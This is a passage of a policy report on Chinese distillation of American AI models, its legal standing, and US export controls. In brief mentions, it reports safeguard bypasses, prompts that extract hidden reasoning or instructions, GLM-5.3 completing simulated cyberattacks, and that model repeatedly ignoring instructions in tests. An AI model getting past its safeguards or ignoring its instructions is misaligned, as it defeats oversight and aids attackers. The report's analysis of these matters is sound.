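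The last row comes from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Users can in any case remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The paper also acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can help people defend their systems.

F5, which sells security products, has compared more models using an index of how well each one resists attempts to manipulate it into giving harmful or forbidden answers. Comparing the July 2026 scores with the number of Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each developer gives a rough check on whether distillation removes safeguards.

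| Developer and model | F5 score | Exchanges Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.5 | 81.1 | Over 151 million |
| MiniMax, M2 | About 80 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | Over 400,000 |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.2 | 46.6 | Over 3.4 million |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.1, higher than all four models. But Alibaba, the company accused of the most copying, has the best score of the four, and Anthropic names Qwen3.5 as one of the models that Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and some of the exchanges may have come too late to affect the versions F5 tested. Even so, the scores suggest that a developer accused of heavy distillation can still make a model fairly resistant to misuse if it tries.

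Z.ai's choices probably explain much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately added training data and environments that improved the model's hacking skills, then delayed releasing the weights because of the risk. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also be a problem for a military using it.

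Attackers may already be using Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

### What militaries gained, and what they could have used instead

The evidence that security services and military researchers use these models is good, because it includes the researchers' own papers, but there is no evidence of use in combat. The House committees did not publicly identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, though their report has a classified annex.

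Much less is known about whether the models made a difference. The most concrete claims concern surveillance. Anthropic says that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups once needed many teams of analysts, and that a single office using an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a national system. If these accounts are right, the models saved a lot of labour. Nobody has published comparable evidence for a weapon or a military command system.

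Whether a military would have had an equivalent anyway depends on the task. ChatBIT's makers could probably have managed without Llama, because by early 2024 Chinese companies had published Yi-34B and DeepSeek's first general language model, both larger than the Llama model they used. The notice for medical records accepts either DeepSeek or Qwen, so the buyer evidently thought either would do. However, if outputs from American models improved both, swapping one for the other would not remove the American contribution.

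McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's commercial labs would also slow the PLA, because those labs make the country's best models. This is persuasive for tasks that only the newest models can do. The argument is weaker for translation or drafting, where a model several months behind may be good enough and the PLA can keep using weights it has already downloaded.

A small lag can matter a lot in hacking. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. A military with K3 would have lacked an ability that the leading American models already had. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 narrowed that gap within months, but no public test separates the effect of Z.ai's own training from that of its alleged distillation of American models.

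## Copyright, contracts and trade secrets

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies behind the distillation campaigns of stealing trade secrets (Lyngaas, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, CNN). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) states that distillation "is not illegal". Both could be right, because distillation is lawful in itself but a particular campaign may have broken laws written for other purposes. No American developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over distillation by early December 2026, so no court has ruled on the question.

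### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright would be the provider's most useful legal claim, because it binds everyone who copies a work, including people who never dealt with its owner. The provider would have to prove that it owns a copyright in the answers and that the developer copied them. Copying is easy to show if the developer stored the text for training, but ownership is harder to prove.

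US law gives copyright only to human authors. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, for example, if someone asks an AI for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, nobody owns a copyright in the poem, because the system determines the rhymes, words and structure. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), the fullest study of these questions, concludes that if anyone is the author of a model's answer, it is probably the user, whose prompt may be creative enough to count as authorship. A distiller who writes elaborate prompts could therefore have a better claim to Claude's answers than Anthropic does.

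Providers have also given customers any rights they might have in their models' outputs. Under OpenAI's terms, customers "own the Output". Anthropic's consumer terms transfer its rights only to customers who comply with the rest of the terms, so Anthropic could argue that a distiller who broke them never received those rights. But the clause covers Anthropic's rights "if any", so the argument would help only if Anthropic had rights in the outputs to begin with.

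A separate American law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Even if tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning counts as breaking a lock, the law applies only if the lock protects a copyrighted work. The Copyright Office has taken the position that getting past a model's guardrails does not violate this law. Even a valid US copyright would not cover copying done entirely in China, where the provider would have to rely on Chinese law.

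### Terms that forbid training a competitor

To win a contract case, the provider must show that the developer accepted its terms, broke them and caused a loss. Acceptance is usually easy to prove, because American courts generally enforce terms that a customer clicked to accept, and Anthropic requires customers to do this when they open a Claude account. Breach may also be easy to prove, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid using their services to develop competing models.

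Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, a rule called preemption. Contract law is state law. If Congress has left a model's answers free for anyone to copy, a contract that forbids copying them for training seems to create a right equivalent to copyright, and so may be unenforceable. American courts disagree about whether to enforce such contracts.

| Case | What happened | Result |
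|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | A customer bought a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings | Contract enforced, because it bound only people who had agreed to it |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | A lyrics site accused Google of copying its transcriptions of songs that it didn't own | Contract claim preempted |
| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | A data company collected and sold public posts from X, which didn't own them | Contract claim preempted |

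Henderson and Lemley consider the Genius case almost identical to distillation, and think bans on training competitors are the terms least likely to survive in court. They also see an antitrust problem, because although a company can normally refuse to serve a rival, judges are more suspicious when it serves the rival on condition that the rival doesn't compete. A defendant might also point to cooperation between American labs. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three companies share information about suspected distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

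These arguments are stronger for a student or a small start-up than for the companies Anthropic has accused. In the X case, Judge William Alsup objected to terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and said he was not concerned with contracts negotiated between sophisticated companies. Anthropic could also sue under its rules against resale and use from unsupported countries instead of its training ban. Those rules have much less to do with copying, so copyright law is less likely to override them.

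The provider would then have to put a monetary value on the harm, which is hard to do if the distiller paid full price for what the provider was selling. The provider's real objection is to a stronger competitor, but nobody has established how much of any Chinese model's strength came from distillation.

A foreign company that accepts an American company's terms may also have agreed to have disputes heard in an American court. Collecting money from a Chinese company would still be difficult, because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Alibaba is more exposed to collection than most Chinese companies because it does a lot of business outside China.

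### Whether answers can reveal a trade secret

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. To win a claim, the owner must also show that someone wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it, for instance through theft, bribery or misrepresentation. Unpublished weights and training methods fit this definition well. A jury convicted Linwei Ding for taking internal documents from Google. Trade secret law fits distillation less well, because a distiller receives only answers that the provider sells to the public.

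The law also allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a competitor's drill and take it apart to learn how it works. Henderson and Lemley are unsure whether distillation counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense, but they doubt that standard terms of use can turn a lawful examination into theft.

Providers could respond by pointing to the size of the campaigns. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used software to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a competitor's database. Anyone could get a single quote for free, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many could still amount to stealing a trade secret. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. The comparison is imperfect because the copier could partly rebuild the stored database from the quotes, while Alibaba could not obtain a copy of Claude's weights from any number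 of ordinary answers.

The trade secret claim is stronger for hidden reasoning. Anthropic shows customers only a summary and encrypts the rest, so it can argue that it tries to keep the full text secret. A developer that opens accounts under false names and uses deceptive prompts to extract this text from Claude may have obtained it by misrepresentation. A court would still have to decide whether Anthropic's protection was reasonable if the right prompt could defeat it, and whether the reasoning has value as a secret.

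Wildeford and Bearman want the US government to impose sanctions for distillation, but they acknowledge that treating a model's extracted capabilities as a trade secret "would be a novel interpretation".

If a court accepted the argument, it could apply the law to conduct abroad. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola claim damages for worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Sending requests to servers in the United States might provide a similar connection to the country.

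Economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, is harder to prove. The US agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, which is far from proving that the companies intended or knew that it would benefit that government.

### False accounts and stolen keys

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Many courts used to apply it to anyone who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a police officer did not violate the Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use the database.

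| What the developer did | How well the Act fits |
|---|---|
| Trained on answers from an honest account | Badly, since *Van Buren* |
| Opened an account under a false name | Uncertain, because the provider granted access but was deceived about who received it |
| Returned through new accounts after a ban | Better |
| Used a stolen API key | Very well |
| Tricked the model into revealing its reasoning | Badly, according to Henderson and Lemley, who don't consider clever prompting to be hacking |

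The third row relies on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). An appeals court found that Power violated the Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly accuses DeepSeek employees of using third-party routers to hide where their requests came from and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Henderson and Lemley doubt most of the other claims, but they agree that providers would have a better chance against people who bypass normal login systems.

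In February 2025, the American company OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical under trade-secret and computer-fraud law. It alleged that Pathway had used a health professional's identity to gain access and had prompted the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. The dispute concerned those instructions, not training on the chatbot's answers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers attacks on American servers from abroad, but China doesn't extradite its citizens. Wildeford and Bearman therefore suggest suing the resellers, some of which may be easier to reach. Even if a suit succeeded, the developer might still benefit from distillation. The Act deals with how someone got into a computer, and it is unclear whether a court would order a developer to stop using a model trained on the material it took.

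### Chinese and European law

A provider could in theory sue in China, though copyright would probably not help it there either. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but it treated the user who had written and adjusted the prompts as the author, not the company that made the model.

Chinese competition law is more promising. A revised law that took effect in October 2025 forbids businesses from using fraud, or evading technical controls, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. In 2025 a Beijing court also used competition law to protect an AI model directly. It found that the company behind a camera app had used a cartoon-filter model whose structure and parameters closely matched those of one owned by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

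That case involved a copied model, so it doesn't establish that training on another model's answers is unfair. An American provider would also have to show that a Chinese company had harmed its business, which is difficult for Anthropic because it refuses to sell Claude in China.

European copyright law also protects only human creations, but European contract law may favor providers more than American law does. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website. The EU's highest court held that if European database law doesn't protect a collection of data, it doesn't stop the owner from restricting its use by contract. The EU's trade-secrets directive permits reverse engineering unless the person doing it has a valid legal duty not to, and a provider could argue that its terms create such a duty.

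### A company that buys conversations second-hand

Suppose a company in Shenzhen has never opened an Anthropic account, but buys 500,000 logged conversations with Claude from a reseller (a "transfer station") and trains its own model on them. Anthropic would have a much better case against the reseller than against the company.

| Ground | Against the reseller | Against the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in Claude's answers | Fails, because they have no human author | Fails for the same reason |
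| Contract | Strong, if the reseller accepted terms that ban resale | Fails, because the buyer agreed to nothing |
| Trade secrets | Weak for ordinary answers | Possible if the logs contain hidden reasoning and the buyer had reason to know how the reseller got it |
| Computer fraud | Strong if the reseller used stolen keys | Weak unless the buyer helped to plan it |
| Chinese competition law | Possible | Possible, because the law covers using data as well as obtaining it |

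A buyer that controls its reseller, as Anthropic alleges MiniMax did through a shell company, faces much more legal risk than an independent buyer that asks few questions. A court could treat the controlling buyer and the reseller as one business.

Copyright would close this gap if it applied. ROSS Intelligence, an American start-up, wanted to train a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS was refused a licence and then got the content through a contractor, LegalEase (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*). ROSS trained on LegalEase's memos, and a judge found that these looked more like Westlaw's summaries than like the court opinions they described, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Using a contractor did not protect ROSS, because Thomson Reuters owned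 a copyright in the summaries.

The reseller's customers may have a better claim against the Shenzhen company than Anthropic does. People wrote the customers' side of the conversations, so they or their employers may own copyright in the longer messages and the code they pasted in. If the logs include names and contact details, privacy law may also protect the customers. Few customers are likely to find out that anyone sold their conversations.

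### The charge of inconsistency

American developers trained their models on books, articles and websites without asking permission, and they defend this as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying of protected works. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026) reported that many people online pointed this out when Anthropic made its accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in claiming fair use and then forbidding others to do the same. In July 2026, Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

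American courts have partly accepted the fair-use defence. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

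Anthropic settled authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. In August 2026, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued the company, alleging one of the largest thefts of intellectual property in history (Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026)).

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over ROSS in the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI training and fair use (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)). The court called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026)). It held that ROSS's use of the summaries was not fair because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped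 to compete directly with their owner.

The court stressed that ROSS's search engine was not generative AI, but lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks AI companies should be worried (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the summaries at all, because it misapplied the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in very few ways.

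The emphasis on competition helps American labs in one respect, because a company that trains on Claude's answers to build a rival to Claude is more like ROSS than Anthropic is when it trains on novels. If Claude's answers had copyright protection, distillation might be harder to defend as fair use than training on novels. But Anthropic probably has no copyright in those answers, so a novelist, who does have a copyright, still starts with the better legal claim.

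American companies can also reply that copying a published work differs from extracting a service's behaviour. An author puts a book on sale for anyone to read, while the accused developers allegedly lied about who they were and ran thousands of accounts on someone else's servers after the owner had banned them. The distinction is fair with respect to the false accounts. But a similar objection applied to Anthropic's pirated books, and Alsup separated how Anthropic had obtained them from its use of them for training.

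If Anthropic applied that separation to its own complaint, it could object to fraud and stolen keys without contradicting itself. The charge of inconsistency is much stronger against its ban on training competing models on the answers, because Anthropic would have more trouble explaining why the ban should apply to an honest customer who pays full price.

AI providers may have been slow to sue over breaches of their bans on training partly because website owners could use a ruling enforcing such a ban against them. Websites increasingly forbid AI training in their own terms, and Reddit has sued Anthropic over the collection of its users' posts, relying partly on its user agreement.

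### The talks in Chengdu

The US and Chinese governments disagree less about acting against theft than their public statements suggest. Reuters reported that at the July 2026 talks in Chengdu, US officials warned of theft, and the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against real theft.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar distinction in September, when he threatened action against covert distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", as Lyngaas reported. Neither side has said publicly where that line is. The two countries could most easily agree on stolen payment cards and API keys, because both already have criminal laws against payment fraud and unauthorised access to computers. It would be much harder to agree on whether a developer may train on answers it bought honestly, since American courts haven't settled that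 question.

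## Export controls and other government measures

A government can forbid a company to send something abroad, such as a model's answers, whether or not anyone holds a copyright in it. The United States has used this power mainly on chips. It tried to extend the controls to model weights in 2025 and to the use of two particular models in 2026, but abandoned both attempts.

### How US export law works

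The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS gives each type of controlled item a classification number and sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions. Sending American goods to anyone on the list usually requires a licence, even if other buyers in the same country don't need one.

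Since November 2023, the US licence requirement for advanced chips has depended on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. An American distributor can ship H100 chips to a carmaker in Germany without a licence, but needs one to ship them to Alibaba's German subsidiary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed the rule in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

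If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign national, US law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Many of the people who build American models are foreign nationals, so a control on AI technology would apply to them. However, the regulations generally exempt technology and software that the owner has published, so they do not cover open-weight models.

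| | Chips | Closed weights | Answers sent through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a licence would cover | A shipment to a known buyer | The transfer of a file | A continuing service to every foreign customer |
| Main way around it | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad | Theft | False accounts and resellers |
| US controls in early December 2026 | Licences for China, some other countries and some overseas data centres | No category of their own since 19 November | None known since 30 June |

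Export licences work best when officials can judge one transaction at a time. A company that wants to send its model weights to a foreign data centre could apply for a licence, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require good security there. Licensing a model's answers is much harder, because a provider sends enormous numbers of them and usually knows a customer's payment details but not their citizenship.

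BIS had also held for years that using software remotely is not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the Washington law firm Wiley, an American company could let foreigners use a program on its server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS said that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet either.

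### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so Olmo 3 needed about 10²⁴ operations. A model at the threshold would need nearly 100 times as many. At the same efficiency, that would take about 110 million H100-hours and cost about $220 million at $2 an hour.

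The rule exempted open weights, so a developer could remove the licence requirement from even the most capable model in the world by posting its weights online.

The rule also tried to stop foreign companies from training such models on rented American chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a warning to cloud companies that helped train a model above the threshold for a customer from outside a short list of countries. If the customer later moved the weights without a licence, the cloud company might have "aided and abetted" the violation.

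The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster says that industry and allied governments had protested. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, so the controls on weights remained in the regulations for 22 months without having any practical effect.

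Even if fully enforced, the rule would have done nothing to stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. It also would not have stopped a thief, although the threat of penalties might have made companies guard their weights more carefully.

### The order to Anthropic

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence before Anthropic let any foreign national use either model. The requirement also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

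The government was worried about hacking, not distillation. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another American company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards that would have let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. It could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

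The letter gave two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers called this use of the law novel. BIS had never before controlled a model as distinct from its weights or source code, if that is what the letter did. Nor had it treated access through an API as an export, and its opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, indicated that remote access was not one. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians. The lawyers did accept that the models'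 reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

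The withdrawal probably spared the government a ruling on whether it had the authority to issue the letter. It may not need that authority to get much of what it wants. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month at the government's request, with no public order.

The order was a crude defence against distillation, but it would probably have worked for these two models. Uren observes that it would have stopped Chinese companies from copying them only because it stopped everyone from using them. Other models could still be distilled, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic continued to sell.

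### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

The rule on overseas data centres has a more conventional basis than the letter to Anthropic, because it regulates the movement of chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets arrangements like one in the Malaysian state of Johor, where a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

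Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so its total is about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

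Motif, the small South Korean company that trained a national model from scratch, had 768 B200s. A Chinese start-up renting the same number in one place would exceed twice the limit.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS will review licence applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned and reporting requirements are met.

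Wiley says the rule narrows BIS's older opinions on remote access without overturning them. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute. The issue is difficult partly because many of the chips were already abroad. BIS says a data centre owner needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, even though nothing crosses a border at that point.

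The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A Chinese company might try to rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for pre-training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly. It would be much more practical for generating reinforcement learning attempts or testing finished models, which divide easily into separate jobs.

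Moonshot expects the rule to slow its releases if it is effective. In a Reuters article published by The Business Times, people familiar with the matter said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this could grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. The longer interval would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the US frontier, if each release came as close to the frontier as before.

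That forecast comes from unnamed people and is about a complete loss of access. Moonshot could still receive licensed computing, rent below the limit or use chips in China. In January 2026, BIS had also made it easier to sell some American chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. It began to consider each licence application instead of presuming that it would refuse, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. Sellers have to show that there is enough supply in the United States and that the buyer has safeguards on remote use.

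Congress may reverse part of this. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200.

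### Measures aimed at distillation

The White House's first formal response to distillation was NSTM-4, a memorandum Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April 2026. In it, he promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against the foreign companies responsible. Defense One (2026) reported that the memorandum did not name any of those companies. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a message to Beijing.

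Uren mocked the last promise because it committed the government only to exploring measures. The administration has since done much of the rest of what it promised. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named companies and recommended defences. But it imposed no penalty, and as of mid-October the administration had put no Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

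American companies have been slower to coordinate because their lawyers worry about antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state publicly that companies may share narrow information about distillation, as the two agencies did for cybersecurity in 2014. Its author's organisation has asked the agencies to do this. Such a statement would make it easier to catch collectors who spread their requests over several providers, but it would also give companies one less reason to be careful about what they share.

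Several bills would go further than the memorandum. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*) would give the government 180 days to determine which companies have carried out large-scale extraction and which resellers helped them. Officials would publish a list of the companies and report to Congress every year for three years. A committee would vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, and the president could freeze its property in the United States.

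The required reports could settle some arguments about distillation, because they would have to examine its role in each company's development. A Just Security article acknowledges that the public record doesn't yet show this role for any particular lab. The article also supports leaving sanctions to the president's discretion, because a threat he can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. But he can also decide not to impose sanctions, and a company that expects this has little to fear.

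Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to items it already controls. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre company Introl. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that Congress thinks BIS needs more authority. The letter to Anthropic was premised on BIS already having that authority. In October, a bipartisan group proposed a milder measure that would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on resisting distillation, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

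| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | List companies that extract capabilities, allow sanctions | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate remote access | Passed the House, still pending at the end of June 2026 |
| NIST guidance bill | Have NIST write guidance on distillation | Announced on 22 October 2026 |
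| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Cleared on 3 December 2026 to join the defence bill |

In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China also ask the government to penalise what they call illicit extraction. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is more about dependence on Chinese suppliers than about distillation. The committees acknowledge that it is imperfect, because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product, which makes the model harder for officials to find than a radio on a mast.

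### The Entity List

In mid-June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had been preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. According to Uren's description of the report, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The episode shows how a case against one AI lab can become part of a much larger trade negotiation, although the list was not mainly about distillation.

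It is also unclear how much a listing would achieve. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 but still released GLM-5.3 in 2026, and Anthropic accuses it of collecting Claude's answers that summer. The list restricts what American companies may export, and under BIS's older opinions, using a model through an API is normally not an export. Anthropic already refused to serve Zhipu under its own rules, so the listing gave Zhipu no new reason to stop using false accounts.

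A listing can also hurt a company because suppliers and foreign partners may decide that working with it isn't worth the trouble. A company with a large international business has more to lose than Zhipu. Anthropic made this point about Alibaba in its letter to the Senate, noting that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that it has operations in the United States.

Freezing a company's property would be harsher than adding it to the Entity List, and would cause more trouble for Americans. An article in Just Security warns that a freeze would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and raise difficult questions for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Even an Entity List designation would oblige cloud companies to check their customers more closely. The article still favours both measures, starting with the Entity List, but calls for the government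 to give companies time to adjust.

### China's own controls

China also restricts the transfer of AI technology abroad, and did so before the current dispute. In August 2020, when the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence. Its draft controls of October 2026 exempt published technology, as US law does, so they would not interrupt the release of open weights and papers, the main way AI capability spreads from China.

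Chinese officials have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would cut American developers off from models they build on, while Chinese companies would keep whatever they had learned from Claude.

China has also tried to keep people and companies at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. In January 2026, the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with China's rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. If China's licence requirements still apply to founders' work after they leave the country, they resemble the American practice of applying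 controls according to where a company is headquartered.

In July, Chinese officials criticised plans to add three export-control measures to the American defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Whether chip controls also limit distillation

Anthropic argues that chip controls are useful even if Chinese companies can buy a frontier model's answers, because distillation also needs advanced chips. In July it again called for tighter controls, while saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals to close the gap quickly (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

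The November rule can be used to test Anthropic's argument, because it limits how many chips a Chinese company can rent in one data centre without a licence. The table shows how long 760 H100s would take to do several jobs. The first row assumes fine-tuning runs at the same speed as Olmo 3's pre-training. The other rows treat the developers' chips as equal to H100s.

| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 760 chips |
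|---|---|---|
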